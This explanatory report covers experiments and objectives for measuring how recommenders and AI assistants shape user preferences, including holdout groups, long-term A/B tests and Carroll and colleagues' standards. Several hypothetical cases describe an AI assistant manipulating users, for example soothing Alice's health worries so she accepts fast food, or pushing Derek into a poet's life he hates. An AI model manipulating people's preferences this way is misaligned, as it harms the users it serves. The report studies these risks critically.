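A gap that large would be unmistakable with a few thousand readers in each group, but detecting a smaller one would take far more. If each reader sees one crime story, the company would need about 38,000 readers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point change at the usual level of statistical significance.

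A holdout also leaves open whether the app raised clicks only while it gave the stories prominent placement or left readers with a lasting habit. The table shows the click rate that each explanation predicts, assuming that a habit takes weeks to form and outlasts the test:

| Readers compared | They liked crime stories this much all along | Placement raises clicks while it lasts | They formed a lasting habit |
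|---|---|---|---|
| Long-time users, on the app's page | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| Holdout group, on a plain page | 64% | 40% | 40% |
| Long-time users, moved to a plain page | 64% | 40% | 64% |
| New users, on their first day with the app's page | 64% | 64% | 40% |

Ordinary behavioral validation covers only the top row, where all three explanations agree. Each of the other rows separates one explanation from the other two, and developers can combine rows to learn more. Real readers' behavior may reflect a mixture of all three explanations.

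### Holdouts for medical risk scores

Hospitals need something similar when they update a score that guides treatment, because the treatment it prompts distorts the new records. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes fitting each update only to patients who never received a score.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues' main example is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Aspirin lowers the risk of pre-eclampsia but carries a slight risk itself, so doctors use a score from early pregnancy to help decide who should take it. For patients in a holdout group, doctors wouldn't calculate the score but would otherwise follow best practice. These patients' records would then show how risky each combination of symptoms and history is without the score's influence. The researchers stress that hospitals must create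 such a group deliberately. Hospitals can't use patients who received a score and went untreated, because doctors had a reason not to treat most of them.

A stable score, one that correctly predicts outcomes under its own influence, can still be a poor guide to treatment. Suppose a patient has a 50% risk without treatment and a 10% risk with full treatment, and doctors treat patients with higher scores more intensively. The score could settle at 30%, because a 30% score prompts moderate treatment, which leaves the risk at 30%. The prediction is accurate, but the patient gets milder treatment than a 50% risk calls for. A score fitted to a holdout group would aim to estimate the 50%.

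Patients in the holdout group lose the benefit of the score, but if the group is too small, the updated score will be inaccurate for everyone else. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a well-chosen holdout can keep the total cost for $N$ patients growing no faster than $N^{2/3}$. At that rate, a population eight times as large has four times the total cost and half the cost per patient. If a hospital instead keeps using a biased score, the total cost grows in proportion to the number of patients.

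### Taking the system away

Developers can also withdraw the system from some existing users and compare them with users who keep it. This identifies the effects that depend on continued access to the system. But if behavior doesn't change, either the system had no influence or its influence persisted after it was withdrawn.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on X users in the United States. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from the accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. The assignment switched the algorithm on for some participants and off for others, while the rest stayed with the feed they already used.

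Switching the algorithm on moved people's views in a conservative direction. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those switched to the algorithm were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. On an index of all the questions about policies and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. The switch had no significant effect on which party people identified with or on their hostility toward the other side.

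Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on views. If a study had tested only that change, as an earlier one of Facebook and Instagram did, readers could easily have concluded that the algorithm had no political influence. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that they kept following them after it was switched off. Their chronological feeds therefore still contained those activists' posts, which probably explains the difference.

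The two results come from different kinds of people, so the comparison between them is less certain. The algorithmic feed was the default, and only 24% of participants had been using the chronological one. This minority may have been easier to influence than the majority, or may have paid closer attention to politics. Random assignment still makes the estimates within each group trustworthy.

### Same treatment, different histories

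To isolate lasting influence, developers can give two groups different versions of a system for a while, then give both the same version. Any difference in behavior after the switch must come from the groups' different histories. For the crime-story table, this means showing the holdout readers and the long-time users the same plain page. If their click rates differ by 24 points, the long-time users have formed a habit, and if the rates are the same, they haven't.

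Google used this design to study how people learn to ignore advertisements. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains why a long A/B test wasn't enough. Changing the ads immediately affects clicks, by an amount that varies with the season and with other updates to the search engine. This variation can easily hide the slower, often much smaller change in people's willingness to click. The researchers found it practically impossible to correct for the variation with a statistical model, so they ended the A/B test with a "post-period" in which both groups saw the same ads.

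A post-period can measure changes in people's habits only after the main experiment has ended, which could take months. So the researchers added a comparison group that changed every day. Each day, the software picked a new random set of browsers and showed them the new version, then returned them to a large pool that normally saw the old one. On any given day, this group and the long-term group saw the same version, but only the long-term group had been seeing it for weeks. Comparing the two groups' behavior let the researchers see habits changing while the experiment was still running.

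The researchers tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, people's willingness to click moved toward a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. Their 2015 paper, *Focus on the Long-Term*, attributes these shifts in willingness to the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked on, measured by the ads' relevance and the quality of the pages they led to. Over two years, Google cut the number of ads in its mobile search results by about half, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business.

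This is strong evidence that a system can change how people respond to it, and that a short test can miss the change. The change was probably more in people's beliefs than in their values, since people who have seen many poor ads will expect the next one to be poor too. Click rates alone couldn't show whether a change was for the better, because people might click more if ads had become either more useful or more misleading. Google therefore needed separate measures of quality.

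### Staggered rollout

A company can make a similar comparison by giving people the new version at different times. If one group of readers gets the new page in January and another in March, both groups are using the same page in the same season in March. A difference between them measures the effect of the first group's two extra months of use.

Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), a team at Microsoft, set out the mathematics of this design in *Novelty and Primacy*. They divide users into many groups that switch to the new version one after another, like the rungs of a ladder. This is expensive because each group is small. They therefore propose a cheaper method with only two groups, one on the old version and one on the new:

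$$\hat{\delta}_t = (T^t - T^1) - (C^t - C^1)$$

Here $T$ is the average behavior of people with the new version and $C$ is the average for people with the old one, each measured in period $t$ and in the first period. If clicks rise by 10 points with the new version and by 4 with the old one, the estimated effect of continued use is 6 points. In a simulated two-week experiment, this method estimated the speed of the change far more precisely than a ladder of 14 groups did. But the estimate can include changes that continued use didn't cause. For example, if the new page attracts extra clicks only at weekends, an experiment that starts on a Thursday will show a rise two days later even if nobody has learned anything.

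An experiment on the Microsoft News homepage shows why the timing matters. When the developers replaced a button for Outlook.com with one for the Mail app, clicks on the button rose by 28%, but the gain shrank rapidly from day to day. The extra clicks probably reflected confusion rather than what people wanted. People who expected Outlook.com kept clicking, and some also tried the next button along to check whether it still worked. Microsoft stopped the experiment early to avoid annoying its users.

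### Testing rival models on each other's users

Another way to detect influence is to assign people at random to two models and ask whether each model can predict the behavior of the other's users. In the earlier table of first guesses, a model that started by predicting 10% for crime stories ended at 16%, and one that started at 70% ended at 64%. Suppose the company had run both on randomly chosen readers who all began at 40%:

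| | Error on model A's readers, who click on 16% | Error on model B's readers, who click on 64% | Error on a holdout group, who click on 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A predicts 16% | 0 points | 48 points | 24 points |
| Model B predicts 64% | 48 points | 0 points | 24 points |

Each model is perfectly accurate about its own readers but badly wrong about the other model's readers. Since the two groups began with the same tastes, at least one model must have influenced its readers. Without the holdout group, the company couldn't tell which model had done so, or how much.

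Good predictions in both directions are weaker evidence, because two similar models can push people the same way. If both had started at 70%, they would now agree on 64% for everyone. The test is therefore most useful when the models differ greatly, for instance when one promotes crime stories and the other demotes them.

Each model also has to learn only from its own readers. If the company trains both models on everyone's clicks, their predictions will become more similar even if the two groups of readers still differ widely. But a model trained on segregated data may behave differently from the one a company eventually launches, as Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating for the Long Term*.

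### Slow effects

Their paper draws on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities to describe how companies now use long experiments. Typical tests last between three days and three months. At least seven platforms also run some tests of a single feature for three months or longer.

Some of the longer tests reversed their early results. Facebook removed several quality rules, including one against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube reduced the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, which lowered viewing time by 0.5% after three weeks. By three months, viewing time had risen above that of a holdout group. When Facebook sent only the most relevant notifications, people spent less time on the service at first but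 more within a year.

Most of the experts considered such reversals rare and thought published examples make them seem more common than they are. Across 200 tests at Netflix, the results after two weeks and after two months would have led to the same launch decision 95% of the time. This is reassuring for a company that only needs to know whether a change helps or hurts its business, but less so for anyone who needs to know the size of an influence. When the music service Pandora varied how many ads it played, the effects after a year could be more than double those after two months.

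These experiments measured activity and revenue, not what people value, so they can't show how quickly values change. But if even listening habits on a radio service take a year to adjust, a seven-day test is unlikely to detect a gradual change in taste.

Long experiments can be hard to interpret because companies keep updating their systems. After a year, a holdout shows the combined effect of many versions, and it may be impossible to say which one was responsible. *SQR* (2018), a paper on how to run online experiments, reports that most long-term holdouts were "eventually terminated without any learning". It recommends running one only for a clear purpose, such as when there is good reason to believe that people will respond to a feature differently over time. A company that suspects its recommender is changing people's tastes would have such a reason.

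### Spillover and dropout

The app can still influence holdout readers through their friends. If friends who use the app send them crime stories, holdout readers may start to click on 50% of such stories instead of 40%. The measured gap then shrinks to 14 points, even though the app's influence has spread. A company can reduce this problem by assigning whole towns or groups of friends together, but it then has fewer independent units to compare. People who use several devices can also end up in both groups.

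The effect of some systems depends on how many people use them. Rodemann and colleagues give the example of a company that tests a navigation app on selected drivers in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. If only a few drivers have the app, sending them around a predicted traffic jam won't clear the road. If most drivers have it, the jam may disappear for everybody, including any holdout group of drivers without the app. Comparing the two groups would then show little difference, even though the app had changed the journeys of both.

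Dropout causes a different error. If readers who dislike crime stories leave, the click rate rises. Microsoft's *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* lists this survivorship bias among the main dangers of long tests, along with the instability of cookies, the small files websites use to recognize a browser. Someone who deletes their cookies looks like a new person and may be assigned to another group. Sadeghi and colleagues recommend restricting the analysis to people assigned at the beginning, which limits mixing between groups but doesn't correct for dropout.

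A better remedy for dropout is to contact everyone originally assigned, including people who have quit. Researchers in the X experiment surveyed participants directly, so they could measure people's views even if those people used X less. Still, 22.7% of those who had to change feeds left the study, compared with 20.9% of the rest. The researchers checked whether this difference could explain their results and concluded that it didn't.

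### The cost of withholding, and who is left to compare

Holdout groups are riskier in medicine than on a news site. A reader who gets a plain news page for a year loses little, but a pregnant woman could be seriously harmed if her doctor doesn't calculate her risk of pre-eclampsia. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) argues that a hospital has three choices: leave the score as it is, update it without a holdout group, or update it with one. Each violates some ethical principle, so the hospital has to weigh the risks against each other. Without a holdout group, the harm from an inaccurate score falls on all future patients, whereas using one puts a smaller number of people at risk for everyone else's benefit.

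Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues go further and argue that in many circumstances it would be unethical not to use a holdout. Their argument is strongest when a score becomes dangerous without updates and the hospital has no record of which treatments doctors gave because of the score. If doctors do record their reasons, statisticians may be able to correct for the treatment without a holdout. A company that runs a recommender can give up less by withholding only one feature or shortening the holdout, but a short holdout will miss slow effects.

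Once nearly everyone uses a system, there may be nobody left to form an unexposed group. A company can still randomly assign new users to a plain version, but those users may have spent years with a competitor's recommender or with friends who use this one. They also differ from the people who joined long ago. As the X experiment showed, withdrawing the system from existing users won't necessarily undo its effects on them.

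Developers can then try to simulate the missing group. Carroll and colleagues (2022) trained a model on past records of what users saw and chose, so that it learned how preferences respond to recommendations. The model could estimate how the same users would change under a different recommender, or under one that picks items at random. On simulated users, the estimates were almost as good as if the researchers had known the true rules for how preferences changed.

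Real users would be harder to model. The method assumes a known rule for how preferences lead to choices, and it works best if the records come from many different recommenders. If one app has always promoted crime stories, its records contain little information about how readers' preferences would have developed on a page that didn't. Checking the simulation against the app's own users would also be circular. Even a small group of randomly chosen people on a plain page would give the developers an independent comparison.

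## Choosing which preferences to judge the system by

Suppose the news company runs its holdout experiment and finds that the app raised readers' click rate on crime stories from 40% to 64%. The company now knows how much influence the app had, but not whether the app's page suits its readers. The page shows too much crime for the tastes they had before using the app, but it may be about right for the tastes they have now.

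To judge the app, the company has to choose reference preferences to use as the standard. Carroll and colleagues begin their 2024 paper with an example of how hard this can be. Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Afterward, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Whether the assistant orders the food or refuses, it goes against one of her requests.

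Choosing between Alice's earlier and later preferences gets harder if the assistant helped change her mind. If its developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, it might have learned that calming her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up truly satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her earlier self.

### Scoring the same choices in three ways

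The model that Carroll and colleagues built in 2022, which can stand in for a missing holdout group, also lets developers compare such standards before they launch a recommender. The method has three steps:

1. From each user's history, a neural network estimates their current preferences. An assumed choice rule, a version of the Boltzmann formula, turns the estimate into a probability for each possible next choice, and training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the choices people made.
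2. The developers simulate the new recommender. It offers a list to a simulated user, the network and the choice rule produce a choice, and both go into the user's history before the next round. Many such runs show how the user's preferences might develop.
3. The developers score the items the simulated user chose, first by the preferences the recommender produced and then by other preferences the same user might have had.

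For the third step, the method represents preferences and items as lists of numbers. Suppose a listener values jazz at 1 and pop at 2, and an app's steady supply of jazz raises the jazz value to 3. A pure jazz track is then worth 3 by the listener's new preferences but only 1 by their initial ones. Over ten such tracks, the gap is 20 points.

The general formula compares the preferences that a policy $\pi$ produces with those that would result from a "safe shift", a change the developers are willing to trust:

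$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t^{\pi} - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the item the user chooses at step $t$ under the new policy, $u_t^{\pi}$ is the user's preferences under that policy, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is their preferences after the safe shift. The product $x^\top u$ is the item's value, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many runs.

Carroll and colleagues suggest two candidates for the safe shift. One is no change, which makes the user's initial preferences the standard. The other is natural preference shifts, the changes that would have happened without the system's interference. A large $D$ is a reason to examine the policy more closely, but it doesn't prove that a change is bad, because developers can't list every harmless way a person might change.

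They call $D$ a distance, but unlike an ordinary distance, it can be negative, if the chosen items suit the earlier preferences better than the new ones. It also covers only the items people choose. If an app made the listener hate opera and then never played any, $D$ would not reflect the change.

### Results on simulated users

The researchers tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. Each user's taste was represented as a direction on a circle, and all the users started close to the same direction. The researchers deliberately made users choose more consistently when their tastes were in two other regions of the circle, so a recommender could get higher engagement by shifting their tastes there.

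They trained some recommenders to maximize engagement alone. For others, which they call penalized, they gave equal weight to three scores: engagement, the value of the chosen items by initial preferences, and their value by natural ones. They trained each kind in a myopic version, which considers only the next choice, and a long-term version, which uses reinforcement learning over a whole series of choices. The table shows the results when the researchers used the true rules for how preferences change:

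| Preferences used to score the chosen items | Myopic, unpenalized | Long-term, unpenalized | Myopic, penalized | Long-term, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped by the recommender | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Ordinary behavioral validation covers only the first row, where the unpenalized long-term recommender scored highest, at 7.49. By its users' initial preferences, the items they chose were worth −0.08. The penalized long-term recommender scored 5.28 by shaped preferences and 6.21 by initial ones.

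Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but it is a drop of about 30%, which many companies would refuse to accept. The penalized recommender's total is also high partly because it was trained to maximize that total. The experiment does show that, for these users, a recommender could keep most of its engagement without moving their preferences far from where they began.

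Developers of a real app wouldn't know the true rules, so the researchers also trained and scored the long-term recommenders using only the network's estimates. The estimated totals ranked the two correctly, but they flattered the one that changed people more:

| Long-term recommender | True total | Estimated total | True score by natural preferences | Estimated score by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
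| Unpenalized | 3.36 | 7.17 | −1.83 | 1.48 |
| Penalized | 15.52 | 15.15 | 4.43 | 4.41 |

One plausible reason is that the unpenalized recommender took users further from the records the network had learned from. Developers who only want to know which of two policies is safer might still get the right answer, but those who set a pass mark, such as a positive score by natural preferences, would have approved a policy that should have failed.

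The method also depends on the assumed choice rule. When the researchers gave the network a somewhat inaccurate rule, it estimated preferences nearly as well but predicted people's choices less accurately, which could alert developers to the mistake. With real users, though, developers can check only the predicted choices. Biechy and colleagues proved that biased users with different inner states can make exactly the same choices, so a network could predict behavior well and still be wrong about the preferences behind it.

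### A random recommender is not an absence of influence

Carroll and colleagues estimated natural preference shifts by simulating users with a recommender that picks items at random. Their ideal was a person who could see and absorb the whole catalog and decide freely what to like. Since no such person exists, they used the random recommender as an approximation because it follows no strategy in choosing what to show.

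But a random list still influences people. If 80% of a music catalog is pop, about 80% of random suggestions will be pop, and listeners may grow fond of it. In the simulation, preferences also drifted under the random recommender, but in the opposite direction from their drift under the unpenalized recommenders. The simulated users have no outside influences such as friends, jobs or radio. They adjust their tastes to what they expect to see on future lists, so even their "natural" drift is a reaction to the recommender.

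Developers could instead use the newest items, the most popular ones or a human editor's picks. Each would probably lead to somewhat different tastes, and past influences would still affect all of them. In the experiment on X, people who switched to the chronological feed still saw posts from activists the algorithm had led them to follow.

A random recommender may be a sensible reference for measuring what a particular ranking method adds. It is less suitable for finding out what someone would have wanted if they had never used the app, because they would have spent that time doing something else.

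### How much people change anyway

Outside a simulation, preferences also change for reasons unrelated to any app. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. In each survey, participants described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, chose six of their preferences it might affect, and rated them on a seven-point scale. They rated the same preferences again two weeks later.

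The researchers analyzed 470 experiences that had happened or were under way by the second rating. They counted an experience as changing someone's preferences if at least two of the six ratings, but not all six, moved by a set amount:

| Minimum movement of a rating | Share of experiences that met the test |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% |
| 2 points | 45.7% |
| 3 points | 17.5% |
| 4 points | 6.6% |

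The researchers' main estimate uses the three-point threshold, and the ratings that met it changed by an average of 3.64 points. If each planned experience has an independent 17.5% chance of causing a change that meets the threshold, someone who has three such experiences has about a 44% chance of at least one such change. A record of initial preferences can therefore go out of date within weeks, even if nobody has tampered with it.

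These figures don't contradict Kirk and colleagues' finding that 92% of people still endorsed what they had written about AI two years earlier. A broad wish for honest answers can last for years while a person's liking for crowds or early mornings changes in two weeks.

The survey probably overstates how much a typical preference changes, because participants picked preferences they expected an experience to affect. Some of the measured change, especially at the one-point threshold, is just inconsistency in how people use a scale. The estimates cover two-week gaps, so they don't show how many changes lasted. The sample was also unusual, since all but one of the participants were between 18 and 39, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training.

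Participants could also use chatbots and recommenders as usual, so the survey doesn't show how much they would have changed without these systems. Still, a company that penalizes its app for every departure from users' initial preferences will sometimes penalize it for adapting as those preferences change.

AI systems already have trouble keeping up with changes in users' preferences. Li and colleagues used their survey to set how often life events change the preferences of simulated users, then asked 25 AI models to choose the reply that best suited each user's current preferences. One of the wrong replies suited the user's earlier preference, and every model picked it more often than it would have if its errors had been evenly spread. In a further test of two newer models, adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised accuracy by 22 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and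 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. Asking people directly would help for the same reason, though the check would be weaker if the system could influence their answers.

### The reluctant poet

Even perfect knowledge of someone's initial preferences and how they would naturally change wouldn't always tell us which preferences to judge the system by. Carroll and colleagues (2024) adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to hate that life.

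In the paper, Derek rates the life of a poet at −10 per step once he is living it. Suppose that beforehand he rates it at 10 per step and his present life at 0. Over ten steps, a poet's life is then worth 100 points by his initial preferences, and his present life is worth 0. An assistant that serves those preferences will therefore push him to become a poet and keep pushing after he has begun to hate it, even though he will rate nearly all ten steps at −10 as he lives them.

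Natural preferences lead to the same advice. Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant, so his natural preferences are the same as his initial ones. A developer who had securely stored Derek's original statement and checked the assistant against it would find perfect agreement.

It is debatable whether the assistant has wronged Derek. He said from the start that he wanted this even if it made him unhappy, and some people don't regret an unhappy life devoted to their art. Carroll and colleagues judge the pushing undesirable but accept that readers may disagree. The pushing seems hardest to defend if it continues after Derek, who now knows what the life is like, asks the assistant to stop.

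A person's initial preferences can also be a reason to change those preferences. In another of the paper's examples, which the researchers admit is rather implausible, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for. An assistant can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three. He then drinks two, as he originally wanted, but he is anxious and disappointed in himself, and he rates the result at −5.

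The opposite danger is that a system will stop people's preferences from changing. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking game in which a human player enjoys only delivering finished dishes but comes to like any task they practice. A robot partner that serves the player's initial preferences has a reason to keep them from handling onions, in case they start to enjoy it. The researchers call this "reward lock-in". Asking the player again later might not reveal the problem, because a player whose preferences have been kept the same will give the same answers.

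### Eight possible standards

The 2024 paper compares eight objectives, each of which could also serve as a standard for judging a system. Most of them add up a person's ratings of everything the system does, as real-time reward does, but they differ in whose reward function supplies the ratings. It could belong to the person at each moment, at the start or at the end, or to the person they would have become without the system. In the table, "inaction" means the system does nothing:

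| Objective | What it rewards | Where it fails | What it recommends for Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | High ratings at each moment from the person as they then are | Pays for turning people into more generous raters | Leave him alone |
| Final reward | High ratings of the whole period from the person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections | Encourage him until the last step, then stop |
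| Initial reward | High ratings of every step by the person's starting preferences | Can lock preferences in, or make the later person miserable | Encourage him |
| Natural-shift reward | High ratings by the preferences the person would have had under inaction | Gives no credit for helping people develop better preferences than they otherwise would have | Encourage him |
| Constrained real-time reward | High real-time ratings, if preferences develop exactly as under inaction | Forbids helpful influence and often leaves little but inaction | Leave him alone |
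| Myopic reward | A high rating of the next step only | Still pays for quick influence such as clickbait, and gives up planning | Encourage him |
| Privileged reward | High ratings by one reward function that developers consider correct | Someone has to choose it, and serving it can still change the person for the worse | Depends on which Derek they choose |
| Unambiguous desirability | Policies that every version of the person rates at least as high as inaction | A single objection is enough to block a policy | Leave him alone |

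The recommendation under final reward is the strangest. Stopping just before the end is presumably best, because Derek's ambition then returns and, once ambitious again, he approves of all the time he spent being miserable. A system judged only by people's final preferences has a strong incentive to influence those preferences.

Common practice is closest to the standards that are most open to influence. Recommenders, for example, use real-time reward. Training a chatbot on people's comparisons of finished answers resembles final reward, since people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. It also resembles myopic reward, since the training usually deals with one answer at a time. Carroll and colleagues stress that these matches are loose and depend on simplifying assumptions.

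One option is privileged reward, which would judge the assistant by what Alice would want if she were calm, fully informed and free of bias. Philosophers have long discussed such ideal observers, but developers can't consult one. They would have to guess what the ideal Alice wants, and could easily substitute their own opinions about what she should eat.

Another option is to give some weight to the preferences of every version of the person. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that people facing a life-changing decision use a weighted average of their different selves' values. Carroll and colleagues consider this real progress but note that it is unclear how to choose the weights. If a person reconsiders the weights at each decision, even reasonable ones could lead to plans that contradict one another.

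### When only inaction passes

Unambiguous desirability is the most cautious of the eight. If $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the total rating that a policy $\pi$ can expect from the version of the person with cognitive state $\theta$, the policy passes only if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. The full objective adds a tie-breaker called Pareto efficiency. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that no other passing policy beats for some version of the person without being worse for another.

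The standard does allow some influence. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An assistant can encourage either career or leave Taylor stuck. Suppose the ratings are as follows:

| | Stay stuck | Become a cook | Become a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor now | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Taylor as a cook | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Taylor as a teacher | 0 | 5 | 10 |

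Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher disagree about which career is best, but every version of Taylor thinks staying stuck is worst. The assistant may therefore encourage either career. It doesn't have to decide how the cook's 10 compares with the teacher's 10, because each version of Taylor compares options only on their own scale.

Now suppose the assistant could also persuade Taylor that ambition is pointless. This new Taylor would rate staying stuck at 10 and both careers at 0. Encouraging either career would then fail the test, and only inaction would pass. The new Taylor's ratings rule out both careers even if only manipulation could produce those ratings and the assistant never manipulates Taylor. Giving a system more ways to change people can therefore reduce what the test allows it to do for them.

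The same thing happens with Bob, whose recommender could turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and with Diana, whose AI trainer nudges her to exercise. In both cases, one version of the person objects to the influence, so the system must do nothing, which protects Bob but leaves Diana inactive. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes, developers should reconsider whether to build the system at all. That is sensible advice for a conspiracy feed, but it would also rule out much teaching and therapy, where people who are reluctant at first may be grateful later.

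It is also unclear what inaction means for a system that has to show people something. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treated ordinary news as the inactive option because a site that ranks stories by readers' votes would probably show it by default. They call this choice somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait had been the default, the test would have allowed an honest headline to replace it only if every version of the reader approved.

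### Why the ratings cannot settle the choice

Bob's and Diana's cases are mathematically identical, so any formula that protects Bob would also stop Diana's trainer from nudging her. Distinguishing the cases requires a judgment about something outside the mathematics, such as what kind of influence it was or whether the person had asked for it.

Developers can score a system against several sets of preferences and compare the results without settling which set is right. In the 2022 simulation, the penalized long-term recommender did fairly well by shaped, initial and natural preferences. The unpenalized one scored highest by shaped preferences but below zero by the other two, so how good it looks depends almost entirely on which preferences are used. A company that published only its score by shaped preferences would be making that choice without disclosing it.

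## When a preference the system helped to form can count as evidence

In the example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice ends up content with fast food because her AI assistant has soothed her health worries instead of helping her eat well. Now take a pupil who finds string quartets dull but signs up for a music course. The teacher shows the class how to follow each instrument, and a year later the pupil listens to quartets most evenings. Alice and the pupil are both satisfied, and someone or something else changed what each of them wanted. Most people would probably say that the teacher helped the pupil, but they would be much less sure that the assistant helped Alice.

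A developer who wants to use satisfaction as evidence needs a question that people answer differently depending on whether the system helped them. Suppose 90% of the people a system has helped say they are satisfied, and so do 90% of the people it has merely soothed. Then a person's saying they are satisfied doesn't change the odds that the system helped them. If another question gets a "yes" from 80% of the people it helped and 20% of those it merely soothed, a "yes" quadruples those odds. To measure such percentages, developers would need cases where people already agree on who was helped.

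### The fox and the grapes

In an old fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster uses the story to criticize utilitarian theories on which a policy is better the more it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, keeping the grapes from the fox does the fox no harm, even though it stopped wanting them only because it believed it couldn't have them. Elster calls preferences adaptive when people form them by adjusting what they want to what they can get.

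Elster has two objections to treating the satisfaction of adapted preferences as enough. If people's preferences adapted without limit, every policy would satisfy them, so satisfaction couldn't help anyone choose between policies. And the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour would still have been better off with them.

A music app that never offers opera could lead a listener to decide that opera isn't worth hearing, which is a case of sour grapes. Developers can test for this by making opera easy to find and checking whether the listener's preference changes.

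Alice doesn't quite fit the fable of the sour grapes, because healthy food was never out of reach. She would fit it if the assistant had convinced her that she could never keep to a diet, and she had then decided that her health didn't matter much. A few weeks of easy, healthy meals might change her mind. If she still didn't care much about her health, sour grapes would be a less likely explanation, but the assistant's soothing could still be the reason. The pupil's new taste is not a case of sour grapes, because the course added quartets to the options and removed none.

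Adjusting to circumstances isn't always a mistake. Elster opens the chapter on the fable with several quotations, including the Alcoholics Anonymous prayer for serenity to accept what one cannot change. Someone who knowingly gives up an impossible ambition may have good reason to be content.

### Better off, as judged by themselves

A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that steers people without removing any options, such as a reminder or a default setting. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the idea in their 2008 book *Nudge*, wrote that they aimed to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". Sunstein's *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) explains when this standard works.

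It works well when people already want what the nudge helps them do. Luke wants to take his heart medication but forgets, so he is glad when his doctor texts him reminders. It also works for people who want help with self-control. Ted wishes he could stop smoking, and frightening pictures on cigarette packets finally make him quit. Alice's first request is like Ted's wish, because she asked for protection against her own later cravings, and the assistant failed her when judged by that request.

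The standard is harder to apply when the nudge creates the judgment that approves it. In one example, Mary's health insurer enrolls her by default in a cheap plan with limited coverage, and she prefers it. If the default were an expensive plan with better coverage, she would prefer that one. Sunstein admits that such approval may not be entirely comforting, and recalls the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where the hero has learned to love Big Brother.

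Sunstein replies that the standard still rules some nudges out. In his example, Gretchen enjoys high-calorie lunches until her employer rearranges the cafeteria to make salad and fruit more prominent, and she starts choosing them and likes them. If she had disliked the salad, the nudge would have failed the standard. To choose among the nudges that pass, Sunstein suggests studying people's welfare directly or finding out what informed people actively choose. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about life-changing decisions, where people might be happy whichever option they take.

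A developer can therefore learn more from a user's later regret than from her later endorsement. If Alice regretted the burgers, the developer would have good reason to doubt that the assistant had helped her, but her approval is only weak evidence that it had.

Sunstein's two suggestions would add evidence that doesn't depend on Alice's approval. A doctor could measure her blood pressure, and the developers could look at what well-informed people with her condition eat without an assistant. But someone would still have to weigh her health against her enjoyment, and she might have good reasons to choose differently from other patients. The pupil's case has no obvious measure equivalent to blood pressure.

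### Judgments that depend on the setting

In *Better off, as judged by themselves*, a reply to Sunstein, Sugden (2017) argues that even the approval people give after a nudge may not be stable. One of Sunstein's examples is Thomas, whose doctor recommends an operation by stressing what he could lose without it. Thomas agrees and is happy with his decision. But if he reads a medical website just before surgery that stresses the risks of operating, he may wish he had refused. Thomas's judgment depends on how someone describes the options, so we can't use it to decide which description he should have when he judges.

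Alice's contentment may depend on the assistant's reassuring descriptions in the same way. If the developers ask her about it inside the app, they learn what she thinks in the setting the assistant created.

Sugden found a similar problem in Sunstein's own evidence. Sunstein had asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issues, and 70% said they did. But the question began by saying that many people believe they have one, which Sugden calls "a classic nudge in itself". Sugden thought it would be better to count how many people use tools to restrain themselves. One such tool is a "panic button" that lets gamblers lock themselves out of their betting accounts. According to a news report, it locked about 3,000 accounts a week at a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, or one for every 900 users.

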